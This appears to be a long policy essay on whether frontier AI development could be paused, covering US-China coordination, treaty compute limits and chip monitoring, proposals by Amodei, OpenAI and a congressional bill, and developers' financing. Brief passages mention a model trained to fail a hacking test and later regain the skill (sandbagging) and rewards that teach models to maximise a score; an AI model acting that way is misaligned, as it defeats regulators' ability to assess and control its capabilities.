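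Gao's objection is harder to answer than Johnson's. Johnson's argument, taken at face value, no longer applies if China stops too. Gao wanted development for its own sake, so an American promise to stop would not address his objection. He is an adviser and does not decide Chinese policy, but for a joint stop, people who share his view would have to be convinced that frontier AI is dangerous to China itself.

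In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) thinks coordination between the West and China is possible. If people in the West can understand why building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would be catastrophic, so can people in China, and neither side wants to destroy itself. Grace adds that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. Both arguments assume that governments take the danger seriously, which Trump publicly did not do in autumn 2026.

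Even if two governments were willing to stop, they might not trust each other. In January, Amodei saw no way to persuade autocracies to stop, given how valuable the technology is and how hard it would be to enforce an agreement in any meaningful way. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out the related objection that a pause might be feasible in principle but would not last because the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other".

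The Cold War is the usual counter-example. The United States and the Soviet Union could not assume that the other would show restraint, so they created mechanisms to limit the arms race, according to Financial Express. This shows that hostile states can make agreements about a technology they believe their survival depends on. But both kept their nuclear weapons, so the example is better evidence that states could agree to limit AI than that they could agree to stop it completely.

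### Is the knowledge too widespread to contain?

Zhuo and colleagues note that even a model kept behind access controls can leak, and that other developers can copy it. Capabilities spread quickly. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models only 4.4 months behind the top American proprietary ones, which is close to the lower end of AISI's range for cyber tasks.

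Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward and keep hiring the same few people from each other. His count is too low, since Google DeepMind also builds frontier models, and developers a few months behind matter too. But he is right that knowing how to build a frontier model is very different from having the chips and money to do it. Amodei relied on the same difference when he proposed denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment to delay them by a few years. His proposal would achieve nothing if the simple formula were all that a country needed.

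A short lag also doesn't prove that the followers could keep advancing without the leaders. Following is easier because the leader has already shown what works. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has said Chinese AI companies tried to extract capabilities from its models. If the American companies stopped, the followers might catch up within months and then slow down because they had nobody left to copy, or they might have enough chips and talent to keep going. Measurements of the lag can't show which would happen, because the leaders have never stopped.

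Nuclear weapons show that knowledge of how to build a technology can spread much further than the technology itself. Borretti points out that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted the bomb, and that even North Korea managed to build one. Yet fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than the dozens someone might have predicted early on. The comparison is less encouraging for software that is already public, because a government can monitor a uranium plant but can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

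### Is there too much money at stake to stop?

Amodei called the money a "trap" because AI is such a "glittering prize" that it is very hard for civilisation to impose any restraint on it. He also observed that data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the financial interests of large technology companies. Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" in September, making the point more bluntly.

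In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that profit steers emerging technologies, but he argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation affects which uses are profitable. Future profits are a real reason to continue, but a government can reduce them by taxing, restricting or banning the work that would produce them. Whether a government would be willing to do so is a political question, and the companies' wealth makes it harder for governments to act.

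The money that companies have already spent is a sunk cost, which they can't recover by continuing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has spent $50 billion on data centres, and its next model would cost another $10 billion and bring in $8 billion. The developer should stop, because continuing would lose a further $2 billion without recovering any of the $50 billion.

Contracts can reverse this result. If the developer has promised a cloud company $6 billion of that $10 billion whether or not it trains the model, stopping loses $6 billion while continuing still loses only $2 billion, so it will continue. But if it can use the same computers to sell $5 billion worth of access to its existing models, stopping loses only $1 billion and is again the better choice. How much past commitments push a developer to continue therefore depends on what else it can do with the computers.

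Debt can give a company's owners a reason to continue even when stopping would preserve more value. Suppose an AI developer owes $20 billion and would be worth $15 billion if it stopped. The lenders would take all of it, leaving the shareholders nothing. If the developer instead built a risky new model, it would have a 20% chance of being worth $40 billion and an 80% chance of being worth $5 billion. Its average value would be $12 billion, less than if it stopped. But the shareholders would vote to continue because they would have a 20% chance of keeping $20 billion after the debt was repaid.

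Shareholders who expect rapid growth put pressure on a company even if it has no debts. The Times of Israel lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public among the obstacles to a slowdown, and The Week reports that September's warnings caused technology stocks to fall sharply. A fall in share prices would make many people poorer and might cost executives their jobs. The fall would not by itself make stopping unaffordable, because a company whose shares have halved can still pay its bills if its customers keep paying.

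Hospitals and software companies that rely on AI could keep using today's models after developers stopped training new ones, so the public's reliance on AI is a weaker reason to expect development to continue than it first appears. If all developers stopped together, none would lose customers to a rival's better model. The investors who paid for growth and the suppliers who build data centres would lose most, and they would lobby against a stop.

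### Have governments stopped profitable technologies before?

Grace argues that restraint is common. In her view, concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed technologies with substantial economic value, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic forces can also be weak when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

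Human germline editing, which makes heritable changes to an embryo's DNA, is one of the most striking cases. It could make a scientist famous, and a country that used it to produce healthier or more intelligent citizens might gain an advantage over its rivals. Yet countries with very different political systems barely pursue it, and according to Grace, they never explicitly agreed to hold back. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies there.

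Germline editing is an imperfect comparison for AI. When governments restricted it, it had no large industry, shareholders or hundreds of millions of users, so few people lost money. A country that held back also risked little in the short term, because edited babies take decades to grow up, whereas a better AI model can be useful the day it is released. Many people also find designing children repugnant, but few feel that way about a programming assistant.

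In one respect, though, AI should be easier to restrain than embryo editing. Training a frontier model takes enough chips and electricity to attract attention, while a small team can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. Governments have largely enforced the ban on embryo editing even though violations are harder to detect, which suggests that willingness to enforce a ban matters more than ease of detection.

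Scientists have restrained their own research before, but companies may be less willing to do so. In 1975, researchers who had already voluntarily paused some experiments met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, a new technology that combines genes from different organisms. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the meeting with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but warns that commercial rivals "rarely hold back". It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

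That is a strong argument against relying on companies to restrain themselves, but a weaker one against regulation. The rest of the airline industry suggests that regulation can work even when companies compete fiercely. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told The Times of Israel that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes".

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI than germline editing is, because it already had an industry, expensive plants and powerful supporters when opposition grew. Many countries still run nuclear power stations, so Borretti exaggerates in calling nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere", but regulation has made it grow far more slowly than it could have. Most of Grace's other examples are also of technologies that were slowed rather than permanently stopped.

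Slowing AI development would still matter a great deal for the cyber forecast. At AISI's estimated pace, a one-year delay would postpone a sixfold increase in the time horizon, and defenders could use that year to repair many old systems. Grace criticises people who assume that a temporary delay is worthless.

### Can a belief in inevitability make itself true?

Some critics argue that AI seems unstoppable partly because people keep saying it is. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces how early speculations about intelligent machines were repeated so often that they "acquired the weight of prophecy". In Borretti's account, an executive who is sure that superintelligence is coming concludes that their company must build it first, a security official concludes that their country must beat China, and people who work on AI safety try to make the technology go well and never consider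 preventing it.

Grace's game shows when this could happen. Suppose that building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, and that you think your rival will build with probability *q*. Your expected payoff is −1 − 5*q* if you build and −10*q* if you hold back, so building is better whenever *q* is above 20%. Two players who each put the chance of the other building at 10% will both hold back, but if each puts it at 30%, both will build, and each will take the other's decision as proof that they were right.

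But the effect depends on the payoffs. In the version with no risk of destruction, each player builds regardless of what they believe about the other, so changing their beliefs would make no difference. The charge is therefore most convincing when aimed at people who would stop if their rivals did. Judging by the September proposals, several heads of AI companies seem to see themselves that way, at least about slowing down, though some of their critics suspect a sales tactic. The charge is weak against someone like Gao, who wants development to continue in any case.

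Nor does it prove the prediction false, since people can repeat a claim for self-interested reasons and still be right. To show that the belief itself drives development, we would need cases where decision-makers slowed down because they had become less convinced of inevitability. Amodei's change of mind comes closest, but the reasons he gave were new dangers, not a new view of what his rivals would do.

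### Preparing for progress without predicting it

Zhuo and colleagues call attacks with AI agents "inevitable", but they do not predict that frontier AI development will continue. They only advise defenders to plan as if it will, which can be good advice even if development stops. They accept that economic constraints, regulatory pressure or diminishing returns could cause a plateau, and that the worst cyber risks might then never materialise, but they call it risky to base security planning on that hope.

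One of their reasons is that AI models already strain existing defences, so some of the danger would remain even if AI progress stalled. The attacks of autumn 2026, which used cheap models, support this. Another of their reasons is that AI progress has been uneven, with apparent stagnation followed by sudden advances. A defender who relaxed during a quiet year could be unprepared for a jump like the one from earlier models to Mythos Preview.

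These are reasons to prepare, but they don't show how much preparation is worth paying for. If *p* is the probability that development continues, a defensive measure that costs *C* is worthwhile on average when

*p* × (losses prevented if development continues) + (1 − *p*) × (losses prevented if it stops) > *C*

Suppose a measure would save a company $500,000 if AI development continued and $40,000 if it stopped (these figures are invented). If the measure costs $30,000, the company should adopt it even if it is certain development will stop. If it costs $100,000, it is worthwhile when the chance of continued development is above 13%, so a company that thinks a halt is likely should still pay. If it costs $400,000, the chance has to be above 78%.

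The case for planning for continued progress is therefore very strong for cheap measures, such as installing updates promptly, and much weaker for expensive ones that would be useful only against far more capable attackers. A company that a single break-in could bankrupt should spend more than these averages suggest. So should one whose systems take years to replace, because waiting until stronger attacks arrive would leave it too little time.

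David Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, says that "prevention is far cheaper than response", but does not calculate either cost. He notes that internet crime losses reported to the FBI are approaching $20 billion a year and have been growing by about 40% annually, which would double them in roughly two years. However, only a small fraction of these losses comes from hacking, and most of the rest comes from scams. The total also leaves out indirect damage and unreported crimes, so it is too rough to show how much defenders should spend.

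Manheim also points out that the companies that could solve many of these problems are not responsible for doing so. A software maker that leaves a flaw unfixed may save money while its customers suffer the break-ins. Preparation that is cheap for society as a whole can therefore fail to happen, because the people who would pay for it are not the ones who would benefit.

Defenders should install the same updates whether or not they expect AI development to stop, but that expectation matters more for what Zhuo and colleagues most want them to do, which is train AI agents to hack. They admit that this is difficult because good data on real attacks are scarce, today's agents handle specialist security tools poorly, and restricting the finished agents to responsible researchers would be harder still. If frontier development continues, a leaked agent might give criminals an ability they would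 have had within months anyway, but if development stops, the leak could give them one they would otherwise have lacked for years. A defender who expects a halt therefore has a reason to be more careful with such agents.

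## What would a deliberate halt require?

A halt to frontier AI development would need a rule against training certain models, coverage of every developer able to break it, a way to detect violations, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. Most proposals from AI companies and their staff in 2026 would at most slow the rise in hacking ability. A bill in Congress would stop frontier development in the United States, but neither the American nor the Chinese government supports a halt.

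### Rule, coverage and penalty

A halt has to cover training as well as release, because developers may hold back their strongest models for months. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心. A ban on releasing such models would keep them from most attackers, but capability would keep rising inside the companies, and thieves could steal the models.

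A rule that binds only one country delays AI development for a limited time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, they expect the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

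An American slowdown might gain more time than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six or seven months behind, but calculates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they could not learn from American models and methods. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute. The larger gap supports the view that Chinese labs would slow down once they had no newer American models to copy, though the estimate relies on how capability has grown with compute in the past. ChinaTalk also thinks China is closest to the American frontier in agentic coding, the skill most relevant to hacking.

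The penalty has to be larger when detection is poor. If authorities catch a violator with probability *d*, take away the gain *G* and impose a penalty *P*, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *P*

Suppose a secret training run would earn a company $10 billion if undetected. With a 20% chance of detection, only a penalty above $40 billion would deter the company, while with an 80% chance, $2.5 billion would be enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so fines can only partly make up for weak detection. No court can fine a superpower, so Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that broke the rule, and leave open stronger action to disrupt its project. If other countries can stop the training before it finishes, the violator gains nothing, so early detection can matter more than the size of the punishment.

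### What the MIRI treaty would ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had already proposed a worldwide moratorium in 2023, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues go into much more technical detail. Their draft measures training in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and sets these limits:

| Training | Rule |
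|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The United States and China would lead the council that governed the agreement, and the halt could last for decades. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and nobody could use that much compute to train a model again. Still, the limit is closer to the frontier than people might assume. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many had used far less.

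The allowance for further training matters most for hacking. It amounts to roughly 70,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed. The improvement between versions of Mythos Preview came from more training, and some similar gains might fit within the allowance.

### Finding a hidden training run

An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. Each draws about 700 watts, so the chips alone need 20 megawatts, and cooling adds more. Satellites can photograph a building that size and detect the heat it gives off, and the electricity supplier knows how much power it uses.

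A run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time needs only about 290 chips and 200 kilowatts of power, which a large office building might use. Power monitoring therefore works well for finding frontier training but not for finding a run just above the treaty's limit.

For those smaller runs, Scher and colleagues rely on tracking chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Finding chips already sold would be harder and would require sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each superpower would suspect the other of hiding chips.

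The draft would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP at the same 40% speed. A cheat could try to finish in 100 days by linking nearly 20 such clusters. But chips that train a model together normally have to exchange results constantly, so the draft counts chips with a fast enough connection as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings.

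Inspectors at the monitored sites would also have to distinguish training from inference. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access, and hope to rely later on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips.

Scher and colleagues would let the monitored chips keep running so that people can go on using today's AI. They accept the risk that a country could leave the agreement and start training almost at once. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, they think a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild.

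### How better algorithms erode the limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer who obeyed a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP could therefore build a model that would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. After a little over four years, the same limit would allow a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP. Without other controls, the treaty would delay such a model by about four years but would not prevent it.

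The authorities could cut the limits to a third each year, but the 16-chip allowance would shrink to fewer than two chips after two years. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computing power needed 7.2-fold.

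For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

That assumption was already weaker a year later. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. He thinks it could produce many rapid advances in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) as soon as 2027. Inspectors can interview human researchers, but a country could instead use AI researchers running on chips that the treaty permits for inference. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that once AI could substantially automate its own development, controls would also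 have to cover inference, which would be more intrusive.

### Objections to a treaty

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Besides his older worry about authoritarian states, he cites AI's great benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states is a much weaker objection to an agreement that China joins and others can verify. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his real objection is that a pause is undesirable, and better verification would not change his mind.

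Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of human extinction. Someone worried only about cyber attacks would have to weigh them against a smaller harm, since criminals who break into companies do not threaten everyone's survival.

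Their one argument that applies directly to hacking is that, as the National Academies also expect, AI will help attackers for a period before defenders have secured their systems. The Zero Energy results suggest that this period has already begun. A halt would now come too late to prevent it, but could keep new models from making the problem worse.

### Would Amodei's waiting period slow progress?

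The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from frontier companies and notes that they asked for the ability to slow down later. Such tools could help meet the detection condition, but someone would still have to impose a limit.

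Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, goes further. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

The effect of a recurring 90-day wait depends on how much work continues during it. Suppose each new model doubles the time horizon for cyber tasks, and a developer needs 4.7 months to build it with help from the previous one. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, each doubling would take 7.7 months. But the law would stop only the use of the newest model. If that model makes research 25% faster than the previous one does, work during the wait proceeds at 80% of normal speed. The developer then loses 18 days, and each doubling takes 5.3 months.

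| | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 4.7 months | 5.9× | 34× |
| Work continues at 80% speed | 5.3 months | 4.8× | 23× |
| All work stops | 7.7 months | 3.0× | 9× |

The 34-fold increase that would normally take two years would arrive about three months late in the milder case and 15 months late in the extreme one. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A 90-day wait would gain that much time over two years only if nearly all work stopped or if the agency extended the wait. Companies could also weaken the rule by improving their models in steps too small to count as "much more capable".

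Another part of the plan, which could have a larger effect, would let regulators block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. If the thresholds were strict, this could amount to a halt, but Amodei gives no values for them.

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A six-week delay across the whole frontier would make the time horizon on any later date about 18% shorter, but one company's delay has a smaller effect. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

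### OpenAI's yardstick and Kaplan's criticism

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They also disclose that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which somewhat weakened its competitive position.

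Altman and Brockman want to base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki reports its logarithm, the loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 45%, and a loss of 0.7 to about 50%.

OpenAI calculates this figure on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and he expects more at around 0.68 to 0.7. While it lasted, a limit of 0.7 might therefore prevent another jump in hacking ability like the one in 2026.

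Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but criticised the yardstick. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, the loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, by the Chinese outlet IT之家, gives the figures he used:

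| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise a score. Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

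This criticism is especially serious for cyber capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months covers much of the same period, so a limit on the loss would probably have had little effect on that trend. It might have prevented the larger jumps of 2026, when pretraining was improving again.

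Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and both he and Altman would use it alongside other measures. Kaplan prefers tests of finished models, independent auditors inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build the next one. The length of the halt under OpenAI's proposal is also unclear, because it depends on a safety milestone that a developer could reach in weeks if it is easy and might never reach if it is hard. Reuters reported that Pachocki's plan did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

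### The bill that would stop development

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and review processes, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Such penalties might deter a company that is willing to risk a fine.

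Setting up the agency and writing its rules could easily take a year or more. At AISI's estimated pace, a two-year pause in every country would prevent a 34-fold increase in the time horizon. A pause in the United States alone would prevent less, because Chinese developers could keep going. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but it could not bind other countries.

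The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might read those words to cover some current models, and the agency would then have to supervise their destruction. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

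| Proposal | Effect on hacking ability | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter | No direct effect | None |
| Amodei's wait | Slows progress | Up to 90 days per model, unless extended |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Could stop progress | Until safety improves enough |
| OpenAI's limits | Would mainly stop gains from pretraining | Until developers meet an undefined milestone |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stops new frontier models in the US | Until the new agency has rules |
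| MIRI treaty | Stops most progress worldwide, if enforced | Potentially decades |

### Where governments stand

President Trump has opposed a slowdown, but his administration has intervened in some model releases. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. The government can therefore restrict powerful models quickly, but these measures limited access to finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones.

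David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* had similarly argued that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with Amodei's September proposals. Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to frontier companies, which protects small start-ups but not a company about to reach the frontier.

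Even if the charge is correct, the rules could still slow progress, and a cartel that kept rivals out might slow it more. But enforcement could suffer, because a company that helps choose its own inspectors may choose lenient ones. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years.

China also rejected Amodei's September proposal. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping and quotes the state-run Global Times calling the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei gave his critics grounds for suspicion because he wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States denies it advanced chips. The MIRI draft offers China more, because China would share control of the agreement and could verify American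 compliance itself.

Britain has focused mainly on testing models and preparing companies for attacks. In 2027 it holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies, which includes the United States and China. It could not impose a limit on either country, but it could use the role to promote shared tests or verification methods, which would be useful even to governments that disagree about a halt.

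### Could governments hold back hacking alone?

A ban on training models to hack would be less disruptive than a general halt, but it probably would not be enough, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. Pachocki likewise says that cyber capability emerged from general progress in pretraining, and that nobody could have known in advance at what level of loss it would appear.

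Sanders and Casar would have their agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. But authorisation depends on who owns the target. A security tester and a criminal may use the same exploit on the same software, so removing the ability would also take it from the tester.

Governments could instead use a hacking test to decide which models developers may continue to train. Amodei's plan would allow something close to this, since it includes mandatory cybersecurity tests and lets regulators block training. If a model could take over a well-defended network, its developer would have to pause training until it met the safety requirements. This would limit cyber capability without banning all AI progress, but the developer would also have to give up any programming improvements that came with that capability.

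Regulators would need a test harder than Zero Energy if they wanted to allow models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. They would also have to check for hidden ability, because a developer could train a model to fail the test and restore the skill later. They could do this by training the model further in hacking and testing it again. If a little extra training raised its score above the limit, regulators should treat the original model as over the limit too.

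## Could frontier development run short of money, power or returns?

Frontier development could also slow without anyone choosing to slow it. At the end of 2026, a shortage of money was the most likely cause, because the leading developers' spending on compute was growing three- to fourfold a year and few companies can raise revenue that fast for long. Chips and electricity were also scarce enough to limit growth. But Anthropic, at least, now earns far more from running its models than it pays to run them, so a loss of outside funding would probably slow development without ending it. The 2026 results show no plateau in capability, though developers have needed much more compute each year to keep up the pace.

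### Who pays for a frontier model?

A developer can pay for training with money from customers, shareholders or lenders, or with credit from its suppliers. Anthropic's share sale documents show that it uses all four. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion from customers and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that $2.4 billion of the compute spending went on serving customers, and estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

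Investors gave Anthropic much more money than customers did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its public share sale in November raised another $81 billion, the most any company has raised that way.

Anthropic can also borrow. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) lists a $15 billion bank credit line and an option to borrow $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through notes that convert into shares. Insurers and pension funds mostly buy bonds that rating agencies consider safe ("investment grade"). The investment firm Blackstone expects Anthropic to be rated just below that level, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

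Suppliers' credit is the least familiar source of funding. Broadcom makes the chips that Google designs, and it wants Anthropic to use more of them. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and Blackstone will lend to a new company, which will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

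Lenders care about Broadcom's guarantee. When Anthropic offered $4.6 billion of notes without it, some lenders turned them down because they had not seen Anthropic's detailed accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*.

A slump in sales would also raise Anthropic's borrowing costs just as its income fell. It can pay some of its rent by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom at 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if its revenue doesn't meet agreed conditions.

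### How fast training costs grow

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For models such as GPT-4, the largest expenses were chips and staff. Growth may have slowed a little since then. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year.

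Developers' total compute bills have grown faster because they also cover experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

That pace cannot last much longer. Anthropic's bill is now about $40 billion a year, and if it kept growing fourfold each year, it would reach $640 billion in two years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026.

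### When outside capital has to fill the gap

Suppose that a developer has revenue *R*, which grows by a factor of *g* each year, and total spending *S*, which grows by a larger factor, *h*. If revenue is higher to begin with, spending catches up after

*t* = ln(*R*/*S*) / ln(*h*/*g*)

years. Take a developer with $100 billion in the bank, revenue of $60 billion that doubles every year, and spending of $40 billion that triples. These numbers are invented.

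| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or shortfall | Cash at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60bn | $40bn | +$20bn | $120bn |
| 1 | $120bn | $120bn | 0 | $120bn |
| 2 | $240bn | $360bn | −$120bn | 0 |
| 3 | $480bn | $1,080bn | −$600bn | needs $600bn from outside |

Spending overtakes revenue after one year, but the developer's savings cover the gap for another year. In year 3 the developer needs $600 billion, more than it could plausibly raise.

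If nobody lends it the money, the developer can still keep training. It could double its spending each year from year 1 onwards, in line with revenue, without ever needing outside capital, and would still spend $480 billion in year 3, 12 times as much as at the start. A shortage of capital limits how much faster than revenue a developer's spending can grow, so it causes a slowdown unless revenue collapses.

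Fourfold growth in a year is about 41% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. If revenue growth slows much further while compute spending stays on trend, the gap between the two will begin to close.

### Can Anthropic and OpenAI pay what they have promised?

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, added to its filing on 2 November, show revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The result included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO*, 2026), without which Anthropic would have made a profit.

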